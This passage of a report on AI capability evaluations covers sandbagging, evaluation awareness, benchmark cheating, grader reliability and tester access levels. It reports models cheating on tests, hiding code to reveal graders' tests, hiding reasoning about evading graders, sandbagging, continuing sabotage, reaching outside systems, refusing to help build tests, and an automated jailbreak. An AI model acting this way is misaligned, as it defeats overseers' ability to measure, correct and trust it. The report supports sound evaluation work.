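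The game involved one blue team and, counting a practice round, ten models, which is too few to estimate how often any method fails. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model with its own reasons for holding back, which might do well while testers are training it and hold back again afterwards. In another respect, the game may have been too hard, because the red team trained the sandbagging directly into Cedar and Oak. A model that had to decide for itself when to fail, and how badly, might reveal its plan in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts.

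### Whether models do it unprompted

The evidence that models can sandbag is strong. They have done it when prompted to, as AISI reported in 2025, and when researchers trained them to.

There is very little evidence that any model has sandbagged of its own accord. AISI knew of no case in 2025, and the titles and summaries on its blog up to late October 2026 don't announce one. This is reassuring only if testers would have noticed sandbagging. Cedar got through 160 hours of scrutiny, but only after a team of specialists had trained it to do so. Taylor and colleagues think sandbagging in today's models would probably leave traces unless someone had trained the models to hide it, though they say they can't give strong assurances.

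False alarms are also a problem. Souly and colleagues used a language model to look for sabotage in their transcripts, and it flagged a few cases. People reviewed a sample of these and found that every flag was wrong, mostly because the tested model had a sensible reason for doing less than it could.

A model may also underperform because of an accident in training, without any plan to do so. Taylor and colleagues give two ways this could happen. A developer may try to delete dangerous knowledge but only suppress it, or may train a model to stop refusing openly and leave it giving poor answers to the same requests. The developer might sincerely believe that the model was incapable. Such accidents seem at least as plausible as a deliberate plan, and reading the model's reasoning would not reveal them, because the model would have no intention to underperform.

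### How well models recognise a test

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test or from real use. The standard score is the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

In 2025 Needham and colleagues tested whether nine leading models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 transcripts. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model was still below a simple human baseline. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in September 2026 with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The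 newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

Small choices in the method can change these figures. Questions that suit one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08, which is more than the gap between many of the models. The scores also depend on which model wrote the real conversations, because every model tested rated those involving Claude as more lifelike. Li and colleagues choose the questions separately for each model and partly correct for the difference between conversations, but they can't correct for a model that pretends not to recognise a test.

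A model with an AUROC of 0.88 might still, for example, correctly identify 80% of tests but misclassify 20% of real conversations as tests. If it hid an ability whenever it classified a conversation as a test, it would also hide that ability in a fifth of real conversations, where users might notice. They would be less likely to notice if hardly any honest users asked for it.

These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what it would notice by itself. Counting how often models bring up the subject themselves gives a lower limit. Souly and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for the Opus 4.5 preview. But when asked directly, the preview was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at recognising the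 tests, so a model that talks less about being tested may be no less aware of it. OpenAI's GPT-5 never mentioned being tested, but AISI could not see its reasoning.

Models can also mention being tested more often as they are trained. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported an increase from 20% to 80% over the training of Sonnet 4.5.

An agent can also actively look for clues that it is being tested. In a trial described in *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, published in April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and told it to find out how and why it was there. The agent worked out AISI's name and the full name of a staff member, and pieced together a history of AISI's research from the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models. It also inferred that it was in an evaluation. AISI tightened the sandbox after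 each round, but the agent found other ways to get the same information.

This was a test of ability, since AISI had told the agent to investigate. An agent told only to find a flag may never look into who set the task. But hacking involves examining the surrounding network, so the agent could come across the same clues anyway. Removing them all may not help, because an unnaturally empty machine is itself a sign of a test.

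### "It knows it is a test, so the result is worthless"

This argument doesn't undermine a pass on an ability test, because knowing that a task is a test doesn't give a model the skill to complete it honestly. A failure is harder to interpret, but awareness alone doesn't explain it. The model must also have some tendency to hold back and enough skill to do so convincingly. CTFs are obviously tests, since real servers don't contain labelled flags, yet each generation of models has solved more of them. The strongest models now pass almost all of AISI's short cyber tasks, so they can be hiding little further ability on those tasks. Sandbagging is a greater worry where scores are still low, and good results elsewhere don't rule it out, as Oak showed by failing only at CTFs.

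The argument is much stronger for behaviour. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) reports on four Claude models in 297 scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage research. None did so unprompted. But when asked, all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real use, and AISI says it can't rule out that this affected their behaviour.

A rough calculation shows how much the result could lose. Suppose a model sabotages a share *p* of the tasks it takes to be real, never sabotages one it recognises as a test, and recognises a share *r* of the scenarios. The chance of seeing sabotage in any one scenario is then (1 − *r*)*p*. If *n* independent scenarios show none, the testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of *p* above roughly

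3 / (*n*(1 − *r*))

For 297 scenarios that resemble real work, the limit is about 1% if the model recognises none of them as tests, 2% if it recognises half and 10% if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises 99%, the clean result rules out nothing. The testers don't know *r*, the share recognised, but it lies somewhere between how often models mention a test and how often they recognise one when asked, a very wide range in this case.

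In the worst case, a model's awareness of being tested suppresses its bad behaviour entirely. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested, and could take more when researchers removed that reasoning. These experiments show a real effect, but only a partial one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documentation in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says testers have to work out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave when it isn't.

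Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model might act differently when sure the work was real, because it can mistake a real system for a simulated one and behave as it did in the test. AISI also gave the models transcripts in which an earlier sabotage attempt was already under way. Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When the earlier transcript included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, 65% of cases showed a mismatch between the model's reasoning and what it told the user, compared with 5 to 8% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

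### More realistic tests

A model can recognise a test by its surroundings, such as a tool that returns fake-looking output, or by the task itself. Testers can do more about the surroundings. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and behaviour of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and ran ordinary programming tasks in their copy. They showed models pairs of transcripts, one from the copy and one from their own staff's real use of Claude Code. The best model identified the test 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and most models did worse than guessing. Sonnet 4.5 also compared the copy with the older setup it was built on, and judged the copy less test-like 74% of the time.

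Disguising the test as real use failed when the task gave the models a chance to sabotage safety research. The models often wrote, reasonably, that the situation was unusually sensitive. Testers can't remove this clue, because they want to test how models behave in such situations.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested may matter less than it seems. If a real task of the same kind would look just as suspicious, the model would presumably suspect a test there too and behave the same way. Souly and colleagues make this point for cases where the test tasks match those in real use. It doesn't cover a model that waits for better evidence that it is in real use than a single task provides, such as months of access to a company's systems.

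Testers can also start from real conversations. In an OpenAI method described by Li and colleagues, testers remove the last reply from a recorded conversation and have the new model write it instead. Developers have plenty of such conversations, but a safety institute has few, and those of its own staff are hardly typical. Models have also occasionally refused to help with testing. When an AISI researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to help alter transcripts so that tested models would report being in real use, it refused until the researcher wrote a justification. The Opus 4.5 preview refused even then.

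### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity might show whether it has recognised a test even if its output doesn't mention one. Heidari and colleagues looked for such a signal in six open-weight models, using 16 pairs of prompts. In one prompt of each pair they told the model it was talking to a real user, and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in internal activity between the paired prompts to get a direction, then measured how far the activity from other prompts lay along it. At the best layer of every model, this measure separated test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7, but at some other layers it did worse than guessing.

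The signal barely predicted whether the models' written answers showed awareness of being tested. At least 94% of each model's answers showed no sign of it, and the correlation between the signal and the signs that did appear never exceeded 0.19, about what a random direction would give. A tester relying on the written reasoning would flag different answers from one relying on this probe, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

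Testers can learn more by changing the signal and observing how the model behaves. If they could suppress a model's awareness and it still behaved well, the good behaviour would be much stronger evidence. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing such a signal also changed behaviour relevant to safety. When Heidari and colleagues pushed four of their models towards "test", the models talked more about being tested. Pushing them towards "real use" had no consistent effect, but the models had rarely mentioned tests to begin with, so there was little to reduce. Strong pushes sometimes left a model producing nothing, so testers also have to check that a model that has stopped misbehaving can still do the task.

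## Wrong passes and wrong fails: whether the score is right

The fourth premise of the inability argument is that the scores are right. In a wrong pass, the scorer records a success although the agent reached the goal without using the ability the testers meant to measure, for instance by finding the flag in a file the testers left behind by mistake. In a wrong fail, the scorer records a failure for some reason other than a lack of ability, such as a broken tool, an unsolvable task, a refusal or a grading error.

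Wrong passes push the estimate of a model's ability up, and wrong fails push it down. Let *p* be the share of runs in which the model would succeed by the intended means if nothing went wrong. If the test wrongly fails a share *f* of those runs and wrongly passes a share *w* of the others, the measured success rate is

*m* = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*w*

Suppose *p* is 30%. If the test wrongly fails a fifth of the good runs and makes no other errors, the measured rate is 24%. If it wrongly passes a tenth of the bad runs instead, the rate is 37%. With both errors together it is 31%, which is close to *p* even though more than a fifth of the recorded passes are wrong. Testers can't find such errors from the score, so they have to look at the transcripts, which record the instructions, the model's text, its commands and their output.

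### Passing without the skill

In December 2025 CAISI published the results of searching its old transcripts for wrong passes. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* divides wrong passes into solution contamination, where the agent gets hold of the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

Competitors had posted walkthroughs online for many of the challenges in Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions. CAISI found that GPT-5 solved three challenges, and o3 one, by finding a walkthrough or the flag itself on the internet. In another case, agents found a flag in a configuration file that CAISI had included by accident.

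On CVE-Bench, agents have to exploit a known software flaw and prove it by causing some effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. GPT-4o ignored the flaw and sent the server endless random data until it went offline. At least 4.8% of the runs on CAISI's private version of this benchmark passed by cheating, compared with 0.3% on Cybench. CAISI's version had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes, so a few badly designed tasks probably account for much of the 4.8%. The benchmark's developers have since closed some loopholes, and *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that agents' success rates fell as a result.

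A wrong pass usually overstates the danger. Nobody has published a walkthrough for breaking into a particular company, so finding one for a CTF is little evidence that a model could break into a company. The flooded server is a less clear case, since an attacker who wants a server offline won't care how it happens. But CAISI wanted to measure whether the model could exploit a flaw in the server's software, which takes much more skill than flooding it.

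Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. Every model CAISI tested on Cybench tried to guess at least one flag, and some guessed in most of their runs, but no guess was right.

### AISI's count of attempts

In July 2026 AISI published a study of attempted cheating in its own cyber tests. It counted any action outside a task's scope or against its rules that an agent took as a shortcut to the goal, whether or not the shortcut worked. AISI had not prompted any of the five models to cheat, but all of them tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts:

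| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs per model, the difference in cheating rate between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its models.

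AISI used a language model as a monitor to find these attempts. The monitor read each agent's full reasoning and actions, and labelled both the whole run and the individual steps. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases of cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how many it missed. Because it can miss some, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. This is reasonable if false alarms are now rare, but AISI's post gives no rate for them. The estimate of missed cases may also be too low, since the people who compiled the examples could have overlooked the same subtle tricks that the monitor misses.

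Asking the models was not a reliable alternative. They did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since they often described a forbidden action as allowed.

Their chains of thought were also unreliable evidence. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to reason. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it did not have full access to their reasoning. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

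AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has passed by cheating in those results. This is compatible with a 14% rate of attempted cheating, because an attempt that fails or that a reviewer catches doesn't inflate the published score. Cheating that reviewers don't recognise could still inflate it.

### One set of runs, three time horizons

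When testers know a model cheated, they still have to decide how to score the run. In June 2026, this decision changed the result of a METR evaluation by a factor of more than twenty. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

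METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| How METR scores a run with cheating | What this assumes | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | The model could not have solved the task honestly | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | The remaining runs are typical | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | The model could have solved the task honestly | Over 270 hours | Not given |

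An invented example shows why the scoring rule can matter so much. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR leaves those runs out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. These rates put the time horizon below 20 hours, at 20 hours and above 20 hours, respectively. METR has very few tasks longer than 20 hours, so hardly any data constrain an estimate above that length.

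METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The highest is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. The lowest figure is the only one below 16 hours, the limit METR gives for reliable measurements, but it treats a model that took a shortcut as if it could not have completed the task without one. All three also depend on METR having detected the cheating, and METR believes the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

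Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than a result from METR's own test would have been.

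Counting cheating as failure is sensible when ranking models, because it doesn't reward cheating, but it is a poor rule for arguing that a model lacks an ability. When a model cheats, nobody sees whether it could have done the task, so the run is closer to missing data, and counting it as a failure may add a wrong fail. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, though an institute with only a few days may not have time. Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes and putting clear rules in the prompt.

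### Failures with another cause

In AISI's July study, one model worked on a task that AISI had accidentally misconfigured, making it impossible. The model tried hard to cheat, and at one point ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. If the model had given up, the scorer would have recorded an ordinary failure.

AISI looked for wrong fails in an earlier study of 6,390 transcripts, from nine models that each attempted 71 CTFs ten times. Two developers released the models, which AISI does not name, between February 2024 and May 2025. One model, which AISI calls B4, refused the task in at least 30% of its runs. It typically submitted its refusal as a flag, the scaffold rejected it as wrong, and B4 refused again, and this continued for about 800 messages. B4 called the flag submission tool 60,000 times over its 710 runs.

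If B4's refusals were spread evenly over the tasks, AISI could correct the score by dividing it by 0.7, raising a success rate of 28% to 40%. If the refusals were concentrated on certain tasks, the test provided no evidence about B4's ability on those. AISI concluded that it could not comment on whether the model could solve the tasks that B4 had not attempted.

Three other models tended to start a task and then stop using their tools, instead declaring the task impossible, asking the user for help or summarising their progress. B1, B2 and B3 used the scaffold badly, calling a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages when nearly every message should have included a call. Each message without one triggered an automatic prompt to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the text the model had to work from. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to high.

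It is debatable how many of these are wrong fails. An agent that gives up after an hour may have run out of ideas, which is a real limit on its ability, or a better prompt might have kept it going. AISI says its data can't show whether the models would have solved more tasks with the problems fixed. The newest models from both developers rarely gave up or ignored their tools, so the problem may be shrinking. But a keyword search found a standard refusal in 10% of transcripts from B5, one of those newest models, and a usage-policy warning in 31%. An earlier scan of some of B5's transcripts by a language model had found almost nothing. The search counted transcripts with at least one match, while the scan measured the share of messages that matched, so occasional refusals could show up in the search but not in the scan. AISI advises checking results by more than one method.

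Time limits can also produce wrong fails. On the public ranking for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) describes a rerun in which the newer model was 11.4 points behind. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one, and the benchmark's system prompt did not mention a time limit. On the tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one was 7 points ahead. This shows that the ranking partly measured speed, but it doesn't prove that the newer model is better overall, because those tasks may be easier or quicker than the rest. Transluce makes Docent, the tool it used, so it has an interest in showing what Docent can find.

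### Checking automatic graders

Institutes often use language models to grade open-ended answers and laboratory protocols. To check such a grader, experts mark a sample of the answers, and the testers count how often the grader passes an answer the experts failed and how often it fails one they passed. The testers need both numbers because overall agreement can be misleading. If the experts pass only 5% of the answers, a grader that fails everything will agree with them 95% of the time.

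Once testers have estimates of *w* and *f*, they can solve the earlier formula for the true success rate:

*p* = (*m* − *w*) / (1 − *f* − *w*)

If the grader wrongly passes 5% of bad answers and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, a measured score of 30% corresponds to a true score of about 29%. A measured 10% corresponds to about 6%, and a measured 5% to zero, so a few wrong passes could account for everything a weak model appears to achieve. If the grader instead fails half the good answers and makes no other errors, a measured 5% corresponds to a true 10%. These corrections work only if the grader's error rates are the same on the model under test as on the sample used to estimate them. Experts who checked the grader on last year's answers can't be sure the rates still hold, because a new model may write longer or more confident answers.

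The experts may disagree with each other. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* notes that one person can check an objective question, such as whether an agent wrote valid code, but a subjective one, such as whether an answer was harmful, may need several people. Grading errors can also be large, as McFadyen and colleagues found when they checked grades on medical answers.

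Testers have found some ways to make these graders more reliable. AISI got better results when its scanning model read one message at a time instead of a whole transcript. To search for cheating, CAISI gave several reviewer models a list of known tricks for each benchmark, with examples. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average of at least 5, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). People checked every case of successful cheating before CAISI reported it. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, says the reviewers became more reliable when CAISI told them the intended solution. Providing a solution is easy for a CTF with a known answer but harder for an open-ended task, since nobody may have written one.

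Running a grader several times shows whether it is consistent, but not whether it is right. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to label each of the 580 steps that a research agent took while writing a machine-learning paper. The grader labelled every step five times and gave the same label each time for 82% of the steps. It classified only two steps as forming a hypothesis. Pilditch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have formed few hypotheses, or that the grader missed some because it could give each step only one label. The agent also ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so any blind spots the model has could affect both the work and the grading. Only labels from human experts, which the study lacked, could settle the question.

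### How much testers have time to read

Many of the transcripts in AISI's study of nine models were longer than 10,000 words, which takes 40 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If all the transcripts were that long, one person would need about 470 hours, or twelve working weeks, to read the 710 from a single model. Ten people reading full time could finish them in a little over a week.

Newer tests produce far more text. In Pilditch and colleagues' example, a research agent and the helpers it started generated 13 million tokens in one run, or roughly 10 million words, which would take 650 hours to read. AISI does not say in its post on cheating how much of each transcript its reviewers read, but they can hardly read everything at such lengths.

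Testers can read a random sample instead. Sixty transcripts of 10,000 words each take one person a week to read. If none has a fault, testers can be 95% confident, by the same calculation as for repeated failed runs, that fewer than about 5% of the full set have one. That rules out a fault as common as B4's refusals, but not a few wrong passes, which might account for every success of a model that scores 5%.

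Automatic scanning costs little by comparison. AISI paid about £30 to search 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement, so searching all 6,390 would cost around £2,100. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool built by AISI and the company Meridian Labs, can search thousands of transcripts in parallel. Its ready-made scanners check for refusals, signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and calls to tools that don't exist. These are common causes of wrong fails, and an institute could run all three scanners on the day the test ends.

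Checking what the scanners find takes the most time. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber test runs and found three in which a model had got into real organisations' systems. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of those runs would produce about 1,400 false alarms, which would take one person about six working weeks to clear at ten minutes each. AISI faced a similar search after its own incident in the summer of 2026, and had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

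Transect, which AISI released in October 2026, is meant to reduce how much reviewers have to read. It puts one long run on a timeline that shows what the agent was doing, how many tokens it used and when it started helpers. A reviewer can click any label to see the passage behind it. In the example, the timeline showed that the agent spent a long time at the start sorting out permissions, often with help from a human operator. A reviewer could take this as a sign that the test setup was holding the agent back. But when Pilditch and colleagues extended the tool to work out why the agent and its helpers had opened each other's files, 558 of 922 cases remained unclear. They also warn that using a language model for this kind of analysis produces more text to interpret, and that the model's mistakes can be hard to verify.

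These tools seem to handle large volumes of text better than new kinds of error. A scanner mostly finds what someone has told it to look for, although CAISI gave its reviewers an "other" category for tricks nobody had listed. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues say in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the tools evaluators now rely on are not foolproof and need evaluating themselves. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that agents that write their own analysis code may misread the data or pick examples that support a misleading story, and that neither mistake is visible in the final output. AISI expects that both hand review and its monitor may become less effective as models get better at hiding what they do.

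An institute with only a few days can still focus its reading where errors would matter most. A strong new result often depends on a few passes on the hardest tasks, and reviewers can read those in full. Wrong fails are harder to find this way because they are scattered among hundreds of failures, and nobody knows in advance which to read.

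## What testers can see and change in the model

AISI could not say how well the model it called B4 would have done on the hacking tasks that B4 refused. Testers could have found out by rerunning those tasks on a version of B4 that did not refuse, but only the developer of a closed model can supply such a version. The fifth premise of the inability argument, that the testers had the right model with enough access and time, therefore depends on the developer's cooperation.

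People want access to models for different reasons. *model access for third parties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes access to study a model from access to use it, for example to speed up one's own research. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, separates access by governments, independent evaluators and security specialists who use models to defend computer systems. A safety institute needs access to study a model, which even a company that uses the released model every day may not have.

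### What access consists of

Developers save checkpoints throughout training, so testers may get an early version of a model, the final one or a helpful-only one, and each can give a different score. Testers may also be able to switch off the filters that block some of the user's prompts and the model's answers. They may be able to remove the system prompt too, which is a standing instruction that the developer adds to every conversation and may forbid a subject.

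What testers can see varies even more. Some see only the final answer, while others also get the chain of thought, either raw or as a summary. Further in are the token probabilities. At each step, a language model computes a score *zᵢ*, called a logit, for every token *i* it knows, and converts the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

Testers who see only the model's text learn which tokens it produced. If they also see the probabilities, they learn how likely it was to produce other tokens instead. Testers with deeper access can see the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next.

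All testers can change the prompt. With more access, they can also fine-tune the model on their own examples or alter its activations while it runs. Some forms of access let them choose the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, so they can train the model to do something other than imitate examples.

Finally, a developer can tell testers about the training data, the safeguards and the planned product, and share results from its own tests. AISI asked for those results in 2024 so that it could calibrate its own. If a developer got a model to score 60% on tasks where the institute got 30%, the institute would know that its elicitation was poor. Developers sometimes share much less. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which ruled out a glaring disagreement but gave METR no number to calibrate against.

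### Three levels of access

That example comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which sorts the forms of access into three levels, each including everything in the one before. The paper aims to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign the code commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code defines this only by broad standards such as "best practice" and "the state of the art", without explaining what they mean in practice.

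| Level | What testers can do | What the developer discloses | Errors it helps to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query checkpoints and a helpful-only version, read the chain of thought, switch filters off | Topics left out of the training data, the system prompt, brief statements about its own tests | Counting refusals and blocked answers as inability |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune the model, change how it picks tokens, see token probabilities and the filters' responses | Settings for tools and sampling, how it ran its own tests | Missing skills that prompts don't bring out, and errors due to chance |
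| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change activations, train with their own loss function, examine the filters directly | Detailed contents of the training data, full test reports and transcripts | Missing skills that leave no trace in the output, and relying on a developer's mistaken claims |

AL1 access lets testers avoid the crudest mistakes. They can remove the model's refusals and read its reasoning to see whether it tried and failed or misunderstood the task. But their result still depends on which prompts they happened to use.

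At AL2, fine-tuning closes part of the elicitation gap, and token probabilities reduce the effect of chance. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. Testers who ask each question once will usually measure between 21% and 39%, while testers who can read the probabilities see the 30% directly. Charnock and colleagues suggest that this could partly make up for a short testing period. Token probabilities help less with models that reason before they answer, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning the model happened to write, so testers still have to repeat each question.

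With AL3 access, testers can correct overestimates of a model's capabilities as well as underestimates. If they can search the training data, they may find their test questions in it, which would mean that a high score partly reflects memorization. They could also use the developer's transcripts to tell whether a low score in the developer's report came from a weak model or a weak test.

Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate results, but the evidence comes from open-weight models. In January 2026 they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. The auditing game for sandbagging also gives some reason for doubt, since fine-tuning exposed sandbagging models more effectively than inspecting their internals did. For capability tests, going from AL1 to AL2 therefore seems to matter more than going from AL2 to AL3.

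The level names can mislead because different schemes define them differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three labels but puts the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL2. A developer that withholds both would meet AL1 under that scheme but not under the other. Testers should therefore list the access they had instead of reporting only a level.

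### One refused question at each level

When a model refuses to answer a question about making a biological weapon, testers need to know whether it lacks the information or is withholding it, because someone may find a way around the refusal.

Testers who have only the public version of a model can try to break its safeguards. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes AISI staff doing this in the spring of 2026. When a chatbot declined a question of this kind, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave a detailed answer. The chatbot could therefore produce such an answer despite its initial refusal, although only an expert could say whether the answer was correct. If the attack had failed, AISI would have learned very little, since a different attack might have worked.

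At AL1, testers can remove the barriers one at a time. If the model answers once the filters are off, the filters were blocking it. If it still refuses, they can check the system prompt for a rule against discussing the subject and then ask the helpful-only version. If that version gives a vague and mistaken answer, its chain of thought may show a sincere attempt, and the developer may confirm that the relevant papers were left out of the training data. Both findings make it more likely that the model doesn't know the answer. But the model may have learned the same facts from other sources, and the developer may have suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

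At AL2, the testers can write 200 questions on the subject, each with four possible answers, and look at the probability the model assigns to the right one. A model with no knowledge of the subject should average about 25%. An average of 5% would indicate knowledge, because a model can consistently give the right answers such low probabilities only if something in it distinguishes them from the wrong ones. An average of 25% could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it is hiding it skilfully.

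To tell these apart, the testers fine-tune the model on correct answers to 100 of the questions and test it on the other 100, which cover different facts. If its score on the second set rises to 70%, it probably had most of the knowledge already, since the training did not supply those facts. If the score stays near 25%, the evidence that it lacks the knowledge is much stronger. A rise to 35% would be hard to interpret, because the training could have taught the model something general about the subject or about how the questions were written. The method also needs experts to write the correct answers, and it may leave the institute with a more dangerous model than the one it received.

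At AL3, the testers can search the training data for the missing facts. They can also train a probe on harmless biology questions to recognise the activations that go with a correct answer, then apply it to the questions about weapons. If the probe identifies correct answers when the model does not, the model may contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. But probes reacted to harmless quirks in the auditing game, and one trained on ordinary biology may not work on questions about weapons, so the probe's result would not be conclusive either way.

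If none of these tests finds evidence of the knowledge, the testers have good grounds for saying that the model lacks it. An attacker could still supply the knowledge by giving the model a search tool.

### What institutes have had

In 2024, AISI asked for a helpful-only version of the model, safeguard controls and a fine-tuning interface, which cover parts of AL1 and AL2. It also wanted the version that the developer planned to release, since testers can't judge whether the safeguards are sufficient by testing a model that has none.

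Developers have been fairly open about their filters. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters to attack, along with details of the filters' design, their known weaknesses and the scores they gave to particular texts. Testers can use the scores to see when a new wording came closer to getting through, which a plain refusal would not show. AISI has also run tests with safeguards switched off, including the Zero Energy runs of 2026. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, the institute usually tests models with many of the public restrictions removed.

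Access to reasoning has been less consistent. In its July 2026 study of cheating, AISI quoted the raw chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview, but it did not have full access to the chain of thought of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. It therefore could not check how often GPT-5.4, the model that tried to cheat most, mentioned the forbidden action in its reasoning. If AL1 includes the full chain of thought, AISI did not have complete AL1 access to GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

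Even the raw chain of thought can omit important reasoning. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity picked up reasoning about how to avoid detection by the grader. None of it appeared in the model's written reasoning. An institute with the full chain of thought but no access to the internals would have missed it, and could not have checked Anthropic's interpretation of the internal activity, which is hard to read reliably.

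Developers have disclosed least about training data. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that appeared to have given evaluators more than the AL1 minimum, but they relied on public information, so an institute may have had additional, unannounced access. Access to one model also doesn't guarantee access to the next. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By October 2026 it was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to a minister in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

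### The security case against wider access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about sharing a model's weights, since anyone who copies them can run the model indefinitely and train away its refusals. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, later appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

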